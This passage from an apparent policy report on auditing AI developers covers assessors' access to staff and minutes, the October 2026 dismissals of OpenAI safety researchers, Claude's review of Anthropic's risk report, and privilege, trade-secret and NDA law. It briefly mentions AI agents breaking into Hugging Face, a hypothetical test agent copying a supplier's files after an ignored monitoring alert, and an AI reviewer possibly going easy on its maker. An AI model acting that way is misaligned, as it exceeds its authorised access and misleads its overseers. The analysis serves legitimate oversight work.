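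No AI developer appears to have given an outside safety reviewer a comparable statement about its minutes. The closest recorded examples are assurances about technical evidence, which METR sought from Anthropic in 2025 and received from OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident. Extending the practice to minutes shouldn't be very hard, because a developer with audited accounts has presumably already shown its minutes to a financial auditor. However, that auditor was looking for lawsuits and large transactions and had little reason to examine entries about model testing.

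For a governance audit, the statement would have to cover bodies below the board, because most of the argument about a release happens in a committee of executives or in a launch meeting that may keep no minutes. A useful letter would list every body with the authority to approve or delay the release, give the dates each one met, and identify the meetings that left no record. It should also identify any minutes from which lawyers removed legal advice.

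### Whom an assessor may talk to at OpenAI

OpenAI's current rules on staff contact come from the pilots it announced on November 16, 2026 with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol on employee discussions and attestation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI offered assessors discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work, depending on what each evaluation needs.

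Apollo, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, has the most detailed public terms. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to, and Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee who isn't on the list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. In the same story, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack.

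Apollo cannot publish information based on employee discussions unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to an Apollo statement quoted in the newsletter thezvi. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report this and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits publicly an essential part of the pilot.

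There is a reasonable case for the attestation rule. One employee's remark over lunch may be mistaken or out of date, and even without the rule a careful auditor would look for corroboration before publishing it. The rule also gives employees some assurance that a casual comment won't appear in a public report. The right to disclose a refusal is an improvement on METR's four-company report, from which a company could withdraw silently.

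These rules cause problems in combination. Suppose an engineer who is not on the list wants to tell Apollo that a manager ignored a warning from one of OpenAI's monitoring systems. Apollo must first involve OpenAI, so the company learns that someone has come forward, and that person's identity would be hard to keep secret for long. If the conversation goes ahead, Apollo needs either an attestation from OpenAI or independent proof. The monitoring records might prove that the system raised a warning, but the manager's reason for ignoring it would most likely be in a message thread, which Apollo can't read. Apollo can therefore prove claims about models more easily than claims about the people who manage them. If OpenAI declines to attest, readers will know that something is missing but not whether OpenAI thought the claim was false, confidential or embarrassing.

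OpenAI responded to the criticism by saying that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to talk to employees who are not on the list, and that it has a process for giving statements about what assessors have learned informally. Being able to request other employees helps an assessor who knows whom to ask for, perhaps because a name keeps coming up in the training records. But it is less useful for discovering what she doesn't know she is missing, which is the purpose of interviews that Von Arx stressed.

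Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate and, in many cases, on who serves on their teams. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, so it is not a neutral observer, but the terms that Apollo published support much of the complaint about access to staff. Anthropic gave METR freer access to staff in 2025, letting it contact employees privately.

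As thezvi points out, none of the four pilots checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The closest plan to such a governance audit is a second assessment by Transluce, which the two organizations intend to hold in early 2027. It would include information on how evaluation results inform release decisions, so it would be a good opportunity to ask for the minutes and messages about one release.

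### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, announced that OpenAI had fired them the week before. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his account that OpenAI told him verbally it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that nobody told him what he had said wrong or put anything in writing, and that talking to METR was his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think.

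Balesni gave a similar account. He said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups, though she did not attribute her own dismissal to such contact in the same way.

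OpenAI denied this. In a statement reported in the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it accused the three of a breach of trust and claimed that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," but didn't specify what the researchers had done. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, from the newsletter thezvi, also relays OpenAI's claim that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm.

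The two sides agree on more of the facts than their statements suggest. Both accounts include communication with outsiders, but they differ on whether the researchers broke a rule in that communication, what else the researchers did, and whether OpenAI used it as a pretext. An auditor could probably resolve much of this with the policy, the messages to METR and the investigation file, none of which OpenAI has published. The researchers claim in their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies that Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them, and an auditor could start by checking that.

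The dismissals affect audits regardless of who is right about them. An employee deciding whether to answer an assessor's question has to guess what the company will think of the answer. She has now heard that a colleague whose job was to talk to METR was dismissed without learning which conversation was the problem. OpenAI's list of authorised employees may help, because someone on the list can point to written permission, but Korbak also had permission to talk to METR. The protection would be stronger if it covered what employees say, for instance through a promise not to punish anyone for an honest answer to assessors.

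OpenAI said it was still committed to outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, including an open culture of dialogue between its safety researchers and external ones. When OpenAI announced the pilots in November, Korbak called the earlier promise of employee-like access "just an awkward overpromise". Balesni recalled that in his last week at the company he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate at all, given the chief executive's public promise.

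### Claude's review of Anthropic's risk report

According to The Next Web, Anthropic let its model Claude Mythos 5 read the company's code, documents and staff Slack conversations to check a draft of the Risk Report it published in August 2026. Anthropic asked the model to look for anything the draft had left out, misstated or redacted too heavily. The model finished in 24 minutes, and Anthropic published its review with the report.

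The review described the section it covered as candid and largely faithful to the internal record, but made three criticisms. It found part of the text "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, on which the report relied, had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident, one of the most informative about how well its models are aligned, when it could have published a more abstract version. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail if it had had more time, but it published anyway.

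The review's most interesting finding for a governance auditor is that the company's decision to raise its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing on both sides. An outsider would have had trouble learning this from the finished report alone. The model also had access to more of the company's deliberations than Jurkovic and colleagues had as the human outsiders who reviewed the section on misalignment.

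The review shows that Anthropic's internal records contained enough information to test the report, and that someone could publicly describe a dispute among senior staff without naming them or quoting their messages. It gives much weaker evidence that the report was accurate. Claude is Anthropic's product and was reviewing an assessment of Claude models, a conflict that the review acknowledges. Anthropic also set the question and decided what the model could read. A message search can't show what was said in phone calls, and the model couldn't ask the senior staff what they had meant.

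Readers can't tell how much of the material the model examined in 24 minutes, or what it missed. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation tended to adopt the point of view of whoever they were reading about, which would be worrying in a reviewer of company Slack messages. A model might also be lenient toward its maker or other versions of itself. The three criticisms in this review are some evidence against that, but they don't rule it out, because Anthropic was willing to print them.

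An outside auditor could fix several of these problems by running the same search herself, using another company's model if security allowed, then reading the important threads and interviewing the people in them. The Next Web noted in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its public mission, can demand an outside audit of these reports but had not asked for one.

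### Whether outside readers make people less frank

The companies' argument about candour is serious. If staff soften their objections or move them to a phone call because an auditor will read their messages, the record will contain less disagreement than there was, and the auditor will learn less from it. The company may also make worse decisions, because written objections are useful to colleagues too.

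The best evidence on how disclosure affects deliberation comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its interest-rate committee had long taped its meetings and kept the transcripts, but most members did not know this until 1993, when the committee, under pressure from Congress, agreed to publish transcripts after five years. Researchers could therefore compare how members talked before and after they knew their words would be published. Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman's proposals. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, found a similar shift towards conformity, but also that members prepared more carefully. Their measure of members' influence on the debate suggested that the benefit of better preparation outweighed the harm from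 conformity.

So the effect is real, at least for a small committee whose words will become public. Hansen and colleagues looked for it especially in less experienced members, because their reputations are the least established. That should concern AI developers, because a junior researcher may well be the first to notice a problem with a test.

Hazell, Worthy and Glover (2010) studied how the UK's Freedom of Information Act had affected central government, partly by interviewing officials. They found little sign that the Act had made officials give less frank advice or keep poorer records, although officials who had stopped writing things down might not admit it to a researcher.

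In both cases the eventual reader was the public. A governance auditor would normally read under a confidentiality agreement, and the company can let the auditor see a thread without allowing its publication. Staff at these companies also know that their messages may come out in a lawsuit, so an auditor who promises confidentiality probably won't make them much more cautious. Much of the remaining worry should depend on whether managers can use the auditor's findings to punish someone.

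Aviation has worked on that problem since the 1970s. Pilots and controllers can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the US aviation regulator. NASA removes the names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. The system has received a very large number of reports. The comparison isn't exact, because these people chose to report, while an engineer whose messages an auditor reads did not choose to share them. But the reports suggest that people will be frank with outsiders when they trust that they won't lose their jobs for it.

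An AI developer could apply some of this to messages by limiting the auditor to threads about one release, letting her read them only after the decision, and having her identify objectors by role instead of by name. The auditor should still choose the threads from a complete index, because otherwise the company could cite the need for candour to withhold the exchange in which someone objected. She should also look for busy threads that go quiet shortly before the decision, and ask the participants where they continued the conversation.

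## Legally privileged material

When an auditor picks message threads from a complete index, some will be marked as privileged by the company's lawyers. The company may not mind her reading these threads but still refuse, because showing a privileged document to an outsider can oblige the company to show it later to people who are suing it. A nondisclosure agreement helps with most other reasons for withholding records, but it doesn't reliably prevent this.

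### What the two protections cover

American law has two separate protections that people often call privilege. The first, attorney-client privilege, covers communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California requires that the client communicated in confidence, meant the exchange to stay confidential, and did not disclose it to a third party, and an auditor is a third party.

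Work-product protection covers material that a company or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. The Supreme Court established it in 1947 so that lawyers could prepare a case without doing their opponents' work for them. An opponent can sometimes get the factual parts of work product by showing that it has a substantial need for them and no reasonable way to find the same information elsewhere. A lawyer's opinions and theories about the case are almost impossible to get.

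Neither protection covers the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Suppose an engineer emails the company's general counsel that someone switched off a monitoring system, and asks whether the company has to tell anyone. The email is probably privileged, but the fact that the system was off is not, and an auditor can learn it from the system's records or by asking the engineer. Attaching an old test result to an email to a lawyer doesn't make the result privileged either. Lawyers at technology companies also give a lot of business advice, which attorney-client privilege doesn't cover. If the company withholds an email thread about a release in which a lawyer's only comment is that the launch date looks tight, the auditor should ask why.

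### What happens when an auditor reads the document

The leading case on auditors, *United States v. Deloitte LLP*, came out of a tax dispute between Dow Chemical and the US government. Dow's financial auditor, Deloitte, had told Dow it needed to see two legal analyses of the disputed transactions before it could give a clean opinion on the accounts. Dow handed them over, and the government then tried to get them from Deloitte. Sentelle (2010), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington, held that Dow had not lost its work-product protection by sharing the analyses with Deloitte.

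The reasoning depends on the purpose of each protection. Attorney-client privilege protects a confidential relationship, so a client who voluntarily shows the advice to someone else waives the privilege. Work-product protection keeps a lawyer's preparation away from opponents, so a company waives it only by disclosing the material to an adversary or to a "conduit" through which an adversary is likely to get it. Deloitte was not Dow's adversary in the tax litigation that the documents were about, even if the two might conceivably have had a dispute one day. Nor was it a conduit, because Dow could reasonably rely on the accountants' professional code, which forbade Deloitte to disclose a client's confidential information.

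AI auditors don't have an equivalent code, so a developer would have to rely on its contract with them. Sentelle pointed out that in earlier cases the court had found it insufficient for a recipient to promise confidentiality "to the extent possible", or merely to promise notice before releasing the documents. An AI auditor is also expected to publish, so she looks more like a conduit than a financial auditor does. The contract should therefore flatly forbid her to publish or pass on any work product, even if she may publish nearly everything else. Sentelle also distinguished a 1997 case in which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology waived protection by giving documents to the audit agency of the Defense Department, its likely opponent. A developer has a similar reason to hesitate before giving work product to an auditor who reports to a government that might sue it.

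A company can also keep work-product protection when it shares a document, then lose part of it by how it uses the material later. Sanmina, an electronics manufacturer, claimed a $503 million tax deduction and hired the law firm DLA Piper to value the shares behind it. Sanmina gave the firm two memoranda by in-house lawyers, the firm cited them in a footnote to its report, and Sanmina gave the report to the tax authority. Presnell on Privileges' *Ninth Circuit Adopts Work-Product Waiver Standard* (2020) explains that the appeals court for the western states found Sanmina had waived attorney-client privilege by sharing the memoranda with DLA Piper, because the firm was valuing shares and not giving legal advice. Work-product protection survived that disclosure because Sanmina could expect the firm to keep the memoranda confidential. But by using a report that relied on them, Sanmina gave up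 protection for their factual parts, though not for the lawyers' opinions.

An audit report could cause the same problem. If an auditor writes that she relied on counsel's analysis of an incident, and the developer uses her report to persuade a regulator that it responded well, the regulator could argue that it is entitled to the facts in that analysis. Global Compliance News' *United States v. Sanmina* (2020) reads the decision as confirming that disclosure to an independent auditor does not waive work-product protection. That is a fair reading of the court's approach, although the case did not involve an auditor.

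All this assumes that the document was work product to begin with. Textron, an aerospace and defence company, lost on that point in 2009. Its lawyers had estimated its chances of winning various tax disputes so that it could set aside enough money in its audited accounts. The appeals court for much of New England held, by three votes to two, that the tax authority could have the estimates. According to Troutman's *First Circuit Holds that Tax Accrual Work Papers Are Not Protected*, the court reasoned that Textron needed the papers anyway to meet statutory and audit requirements, so it hadn't prepared them for use in litigation. Mondaq's *Textron En Banc Reversal* (2009) suggests that the ruling might apply only to tax-shelter papers that a company must prepare under securities laws and audit rules. The court in the Dow case distinguished its case from Textron's and thought the dissent had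 made a strong argument that the majority's test was too strict.

The broader reading would matter a great deal to AI developers if other courts followed it. An existing legal memorandum that a company wrote because it expected a lawsuit would probably stay protected after the company shared it with an auditor, but an analysis that the company writes because an audit requires it may never have been protected.

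### Why a confidentiality agreement doesn't save attorney-client privilege

Companies have often asked courts to accept "selective waiver", which would let them show privileged documents to one outsider and keep them privileged against everyone else. The Ninth Circuit, which also decided Sanmina's case, rejected the idea in a dispute over the rights to Superman. Marc Toberoff, a producer and lawyer working with the heirs of Superman's creators, gave documents to federal prosecutors after a former employee took copies of them. The prosecutors had promised in a letter not to pass the documents to private parties except as required by law or court order. DC Comics, which was suing Toberoff and the heirs, then demanded the same documents.

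*In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (O'Scannlain, 2012) held that Toberoff's disclosure had waived the privilege despite the letter. Privilege exists so that people will speak frankly to their lawyers, and an agreement made long afterwards can't have encouraged that frankness. Only one of the federal appeals courts that had considered selective waiver had accepted it. The court in *Pacific Pictures* thought that Congress should create such an exception if one was needed.

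Toberoff gave his documents to prosecutors, and a court is unlikely to be more lenient about disclosure to a private auditor. So a developer that lets an auditor read its lawyers' advice will probably lose attorney-client privilege over that advice, even under a strict nondisclosure agreement. If the advice is also work product, a strict agreement may still preserve work-product protection.

### Developers in California and Europe

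Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all headquartered in Northern California. Federal courts there must follow the Ninth Circuit, which decided the Sanmina and Superman cases. Those courts may find the rulings on Dow and Textron persuasive but don't have to follow them.

However, the law of the court hearing the dispute applies, and a developer can't always choose that court. Dow's tax case was in Louisiana, but judges in Washington, D.C. heard the dispute over its auditor's files because Deloitte had to produce them there. A developer could face shareholders in Delaware and the attorney general in Alabama over the same incident, so a cautious lawyer will plan for the least protective court that might hear the case.

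Federal courts apply federal privilege law to federal claims, but they generally apply state privilege law to state-law claims, such as negligence. Work-product protection in federal court follows the federal rules for both kinds of claim.

California law is in some ways more protective. A lawyer's written opinions and theories have absolute protection there, even if nobody expected a lawsuit when the lawyer wrote them. In *Costco Wholesale Corp. v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court held that privilege covered a lawyer's entire opinion letter, including its factual passages. The facts themselves remain available from other sources. The court also held that a judge couldn't order the company to reveal the letter in order to decide whether it was privileged. In the Dow case, by contrast, the appeals court sent one document back for the trial judge to read.

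That extra protection is much less useful once the company shows the letter to someone else. Under California's Evidence Code, a client keeps the privilege when it shares advice in confidence and doing so is reasonably necessary to achieve what it consulted the lawyer for. An audit of safety decisions would rarely qualify. A California appeals court also rejected selective waiver in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004), even though the company had a confidentiality agreement with the government. A lawyer's opinions might keep their work-product protection if an auditor had promised to keep them secret, but no court appears to have ruled on any of these questions for an AI auditor.

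The European Union gives communications with in-house lawyers much less protection, at least in competition cases. In *Akzo Nobel Chemicals v Commission* (2010), the EU's Court of Justice held that privilege doesn't cover a company's communications with its own employed lawyers when the European Commission investigates it under competition law, because those lawyers are too dependent on the company. The court's earlier case law also limits protection to lawyers entitled to practise in Europe, so it wouldn't cover advice from a San Francisco law firm with no European lawyers on the matter. National rules differ, and it seems unsettled whether the same approach applies when the Commission demands documents from a developer under the AI Act. Where it does apply, withholding the general counsel's memorandum from an auditor won't keep it from the Commission, although it may still keep it from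 American plaintiffs.

### When lawyers run the investigation

Privilege matters most after an incident, when the company has to find out what went wrong while expecting to be sued over it. Its lawyers often run the investigation, hiring a forensic firm, interviewing the engineers and receiving the findings. This is reasonable, since the company needs legal advice quickly, but the best account of the failure may then be in a document that the auditor can't read.

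OpenAI faced this kind of legal risk after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in late August, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. It does not seem to be public whether lawyers directed any part of OpenAI's own investigation, which was outside the scope of METR's work. The agent transcripts that OpenAI gave METR were records of what happened, so sharing them probably did not waive any privilege.

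No published audit of an AI developer appears to describe how the auditor and the company handled privileged material. METR attributes several redactions in its Hugging Face report to intellectual property. If a future report has gaps because of legal advice, readers should be told, because a company's options for remedying those gaps differ from its options for gaps caused by trade secrets.

Putting a lawyer in charge does not guarantee protection. After the bank Capital One discovered a large data breach in July 2019, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, which engaged the security company Mandiant to work at the lawyers' direction and report to them. But Capital One already had Mandiant on retainer for this kind of incident, and the scope of work in the new contract was virtually the same. Capital One paid for Mandiant's report first from the existing retainer, which it classed as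 a "business critical" expense, and then from its cybersecurity budget. It only later relabelled the payments from the cybersecurity budget as legal expenses.

Customers suing Capital One asked for the report, and in June 2020 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to produce it (*In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation*). Everyone agreed that litigation had been likely when Mandiant began work, but the bank couldn't show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if nobody had expected a lawsuit. The bank had also sent copies to about 50 employees, its board, four regulators and its accountant, which the court took as evidence that the bank needed the report for business and regulatory reasons.

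The Capital One ruling should worry AI developers, because a developer that has promised in its safety framework to investigate serious incidents will have trouble arguing that it investigated one only because it expected a lawsuit. Sharing the report with its accountant also counted against Capital One, so giving a root-cause analysis to a safety auditor might itself suggest that the analysis had an ordinary business purpose. But a court in California protected a Mandiant report for the credit bureau Experian because Mandiant's earlier work for the company was separate from its work on the breach.

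The company can claim attorney-client privilege instead, but that protection is uncertain too. The Ninth Circuit held in *In re Grand Jury* (2021) that when a communication has both a legal and a business purpose, the court should ask which was primary. When an engineer explains a failure to a lawyer, the primary purpose could be to help the lawyer give legal advice or to tell the company how to fix the failure.

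Some evidence suggests that efforts to preserve privilege make investigations worse. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, 2023) interviewed more than sixty people who deal with data breaches, including lawyers, insurers and forensic investigators. They found that lawyers often told forensic firms not to recommend improvements in writing, limited the firms' contact with the client's staff, and sometimes told them not to write a report. The study covers cybersecurity and relies on interviews, but AI developers hire many of the same firms. An auditor who asks for a root-cause analysis may therefore find that no written one exists.

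### Ways to work around privilege

The easiest remedy is a privilege log, which lists each withheld document with its date, author, recipients and legal basis for withholding it. Companies already produce these logs in litigation. The auditor can at least count the missing documents and see whether they cluster around the decision she is studying. But the entries can contain very little information. In its log, Dow described documents only as concerning "[t]ax issues related to the Chemtech partnership" and as prepared in anticipation of litigation. The company's lawyers also decide what goes on the list. The board could hire a separate law firm to check a sample of their claims and tell the auditor how many it thought were wrong. This firm would be giving legal advice, so showing it the documents shouldn't waive privilege, but the company would be paying it.

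The company can also run two investigations, one by engineers to establish what happened and how to prevent it, and one by lawyers to work out who might be liable. The auditor reads the engineers' report. The Capital One court mentioned separate vendors, teams and scopes of work as options for companies, and courts had already accepted a two-track arrangement at the retailer Target. Running two investigations is probably the best of the private arrangements, but the engineers know that plaintiffs will be able to read their report, so they have a reason to keep it bland. Capital One's own internal report on its breach was, in the court's words, "relatively short and somewhat conclusory". An auditor who receives such a report should compare it with the raw logs and ask whether the engineers had access to everything the lawyers' team found.

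An oral briefing by counsel is legally little safer than handing over a document. If the lawyer repeats legal advice to the auditor, the company waives attorney-client privilege just as it would by emailing the advice. Work-product protection can cover spoken information. One of the documents in the Dow case was Deloitte's own record of a meeting with Dow's lawyers, and Sentelle accepted that an auditor's notes can contain the client's work product. But he thought these notes probably also contained other material, and left the trial judge to decide how much of the document the government could have. A briefing also gives the auditor nothing to check, so the auditor has to trust a lawyer whose job is to protect the company.

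Some companies would prefer to have their lawyers hire the auditor. Privilege can extend to an outsider who helps a lawyer give legal advice, as the federal court in San Francisco noted in *Waymo v. Uber* (2017), but the court still upheld an order for Uber to produce a report that lawyers had commissioned from a forensic firm. The legal benefit is therefore doubtful. The damage to the audit is more certain, because the auditor would be helping a lawyer who owes loyalty to the company, whereas the Supreme Court has described a financial auditor as having a public responsibility. She also couldn't publish what she learned without undermining the confidentiality the arrangement was meant to protect. A company may well want a confidential examination, but it shouldn't present the result as an independent audit.

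Financial auditors have an older compromise, in which management asks the company's lawyers to write to the auditor about pending and threatened lawsuits. Under the PCAOB's standard on these letters, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion if a lawyer refuses to provide the requested information. The American Bar Association agreed in the 1970s on how lawyers should reply, and their replies are usually very guarded and seldom predict who will win. A version for governance audits could have the lab's lawyers confirm that the log is complete, that no relevant facts appear only in privileged documents, and that they did not tell anyone to stop recording the causes of the incident. The second confirmation would be hard to get lawyers to sign, but it would be the most valuable because it directly addresses the auditor's main worry.

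The strongest solution is a statute. Since 2006, US law has let banks give privileged documents to their supervisors without waiving privilege against anyone else. Congress could do the same for AI developers and approved auditors, which would overcome the objection in the Superman case that courts shouldn't invent such a rule. A state could pass a similar law for its own courts, but not for federal claims. The law would need to be drafted carefully, because the bank statute covers only the agencies it lists, and Congress had to amend it in 2012 to add the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bank statute doesn't cover private auditors. A new law also wouldn't protect documents that were never privileged, and the court found that Capital One's report never was. Even with such a law, a developer might refuse to show its legal advice to an auditor who could criticise it in public.

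### Sorting an incident file

Suppose that an AI agent under test copies files from a supplier's server on a Saturday. A monitoring system had raised an alert about the agent on the Thursday before, and the engineer on call closed it. The auditor wants to know why. The company's file might divide like this:

| Item in the file | What the auditor gets | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring records and agent transcripts | Reads in full | Records of fact that existed before any lawyer was involved |
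| The alert ticket, with the name of whoever closed it | Reads in full | Ordinary business record |
| Engineers' message thread, with a lawyer copied in | Reads, except two requests for legal advice, which go on the log | Copying in a lawyer does not make the rest privileged |
| Root-cause analysis under the usual incident procedure | Reads in full | The company would have written it anyway |
| Forensic firm's report to outside counsel | Receives a separate summary of the facts | The report mixes facts with views on liability |
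| Lawyers' notes of interviews with engineers | Log entry only | She can interview the same engineers herself |
| Counsel's memorandum on liability | Log entry only | Legal advice |
| Board minutes about the incident | Reads with one paragraph removed and logged | The paragraph repeats legal advice |

The summary is the item most likely to go wrong. Its writer should take the facts directly from the logs and other evidence, because summarizing the lawyers' conclusions would disclose their advice. The auditor should also be able to trace each fact to a record she can read. For example, if the forensic firm found that the alert system had been failing for a month, the monitoring records should show it.

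The log lists one of the two requests for legal advice as a message from the on-call engineer to an in-house lawyer, sent on Friday with the subject "monitoring alert". This gives the auditor good reason to think that someone in the legal department had heard about the alert the day before the agent copied the files. She can ask the engineer what he had seen by Friday, why he closed the alert and whether he told anyone else, but not what he wrote to the lawyer or what the lawyer replied. The records show that nobody stopped the test, but she doesn't know whether the lawyer advised the engineer to stop it, told him not to worry, or didn't answer until Monday.

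The company could answer the question by showing her that one exchange. But under the rule set out in *Waymo v. Uber*, voluntarily disclosing a privileged communication waives privilege over all others on the same subject. Plaintiffs would argue that the subject was the alert, and that the company must also give them the lawyers' interview notes and much of the liability memorandum. Most general counsel would refuse to show her the exchange, even if the lawyer's advice had been excellent.

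## Trade secrets, nondisclosure terms and control of the published report

A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an auditor will probably lose attorney-client privilege over it, even if the auditor has promised to keep it confidential. Trade secrets are easier to share, because the law protects them for as long as the company controls who learns them, and an auditor's written promise of confidentiality counts as control. Publishing is harder because the contract that lets an auditor read a record usually gives the company a say over what she can write about it.

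### What makes something a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out by legitimate means. California and the European Union use similar definitions. No office registers trade secrets, so a developer may not find out whether its information qualifies until it sues someone and a court examines how carefully it protected the information.

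Much of what an auditor reads could pass the value test. A recipe for mixing training data clearly can, and so can the knowledge that an expensive experiment failed, since a rival who learns of the failure saves the cost of repeating the experiment. Information that is merely embarrassing doesn't pass. If executives released a model over the head of safety's objections, publishing that fact might damage the company, but it wouldn't help a competitor build anything.

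Developers want written terms because of the secrecy test. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who reveals a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. If a developer let an auditor browse its training records without a written agreement, anyone it later sued would have a good argument that the records were never secret. Its lawyers will therefore want a signed nondisclosure agreement before the first meeting. They will also want to see the report before it is published, because publication permanently ends a trade secret and an auditor that is a small nonprofit could never pay for the loss.

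None of this requires a developer to control the auditor's conclusions. A clause that forbids her from publishing specified technical details would normally be a reasonable measure. Companies ask for more partly because whoever drafts the agreement doesn't know what the auditor will find, and a broad clause is safer for the client.

### The clauses of a nondisclosure agreement

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) is the best public guide to the wording of these terms. It includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside organisations that test its models before release. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, and they seem to come from more than one contract, so a particular assessor may have signed different terms.

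The definition of confidential information matters most, because the other clauses depend on it. In one excerpt from a testing agreement with OpenAI, the definition covers any information about the company's business, products, technology or research that the tester obtains while doing the work. It also covers the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. It exempts information that is already public, that the tester already had, or that she rightfully received from someone else. This definition covers far more than trade-secret law protects. If an auditor working under these terms finds that a manager ignored a warning, the finding is confidential because it is her work product. Because the terms are confidential too, she may need permission to tell readers what restrictions she worked under.

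A second excerpt adds the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date, including the model's "versions and snapshots". A snapshot is a copy of a model saved partway through development. Outside testers often receive one before a release, and the public may then get a later version. A test result could therefore remain confidential after the product comes out, because OpenAI never released the snapshot that was tested.

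The permitted-use clause lets the tester use confidential information only to perform services for OpenAI. If she learned from that information that a popular test fails to detect a certain kind of deception, she couldn't use that knowledge to plan an assessment at Google or to advise a legislator. Anthropic gave METR more freedom to use such information in 2026, since METR drew on non-public information from one review when it wrote another.

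Nondisclosure agreements also commonly require the recipient to return or destroy confidential material, sometimes including her notes, when the work ends. OpenAI's excerpts contain no such clause, though the full contracts may. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to preserve a sealed set of the records the auditor relied on and for the auditor to keep an index of them, so that a court or a second auditor could check her work.

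In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends two years after disclosure, except that the tester must protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. This exception could easily leave the two-year limit with little effect, because the company will usually be the first to say what is a trade secret, and an auditor who disagrees and publishes risks a lawsuit. After two years, a finding about a particular model is also mostly out of date, although a finding about how executives make decisions may still be useful.

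Developers also worry about assessors working for their competitors. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had discussed measures to prevent intellectual property leaks, including one that would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A contract can go further by imposing a cool-off period, which keeps an assessor from working for rivals for some months after the assessment ends. California voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor after they leave a job, but its courts are more tolerant of restrictions between two businesses. A cool-off period in an evaluator's contract might therefore be enforceable.

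Few organisations can do this work, so these restrictions could prevent useful audits. If a ban covered whole organisations, METR might have been unable to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, as it did in early 2026. Banning only individuals, and keeping their files separate from their colleagues' files, would protect most of the same secrets while limiting audits much less. Accounting firms that audit competing companies already separate their teams.

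The next clause gives the developer a copy of the report before publication, and its wording varies widely. A right to comment lets the company point out errors, but the auditor decides whether to correct them. A right to redact lets the company remove certain passages, and a right of approval lets it stop the report. OpenAI's 2025 excerpts require the tester to submit any publication for "review and approval in writing". OpenAI said it reviews these publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. Checking accuracy is often harmless, but a company that must approve a report as accurate can delay it over a disputed interpretation.

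One excerpt makes an exception for disclosures that a law or court order requires, provided the tester tries to limit them and lets the company take part in the proceedings. This covers an auditor who receives a subpoena, but not one who contacts a regulator on her own initiative. The excerpts contain no exception for whistleblowers.

Statutes fill part of this gap. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects a person from liability under trade-secret law if she confidentially reveals a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. A US Securities and Exchange Commission rule forbids anyone to use a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report serious dangers, but probably not an assessor who works for someone else. An auditor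 who finds something dangerous but legal therefore has little protection if her contract forbids her to report it. A good contract would name the regulators she can contact without telling the company first.

### One finding on its way to publication

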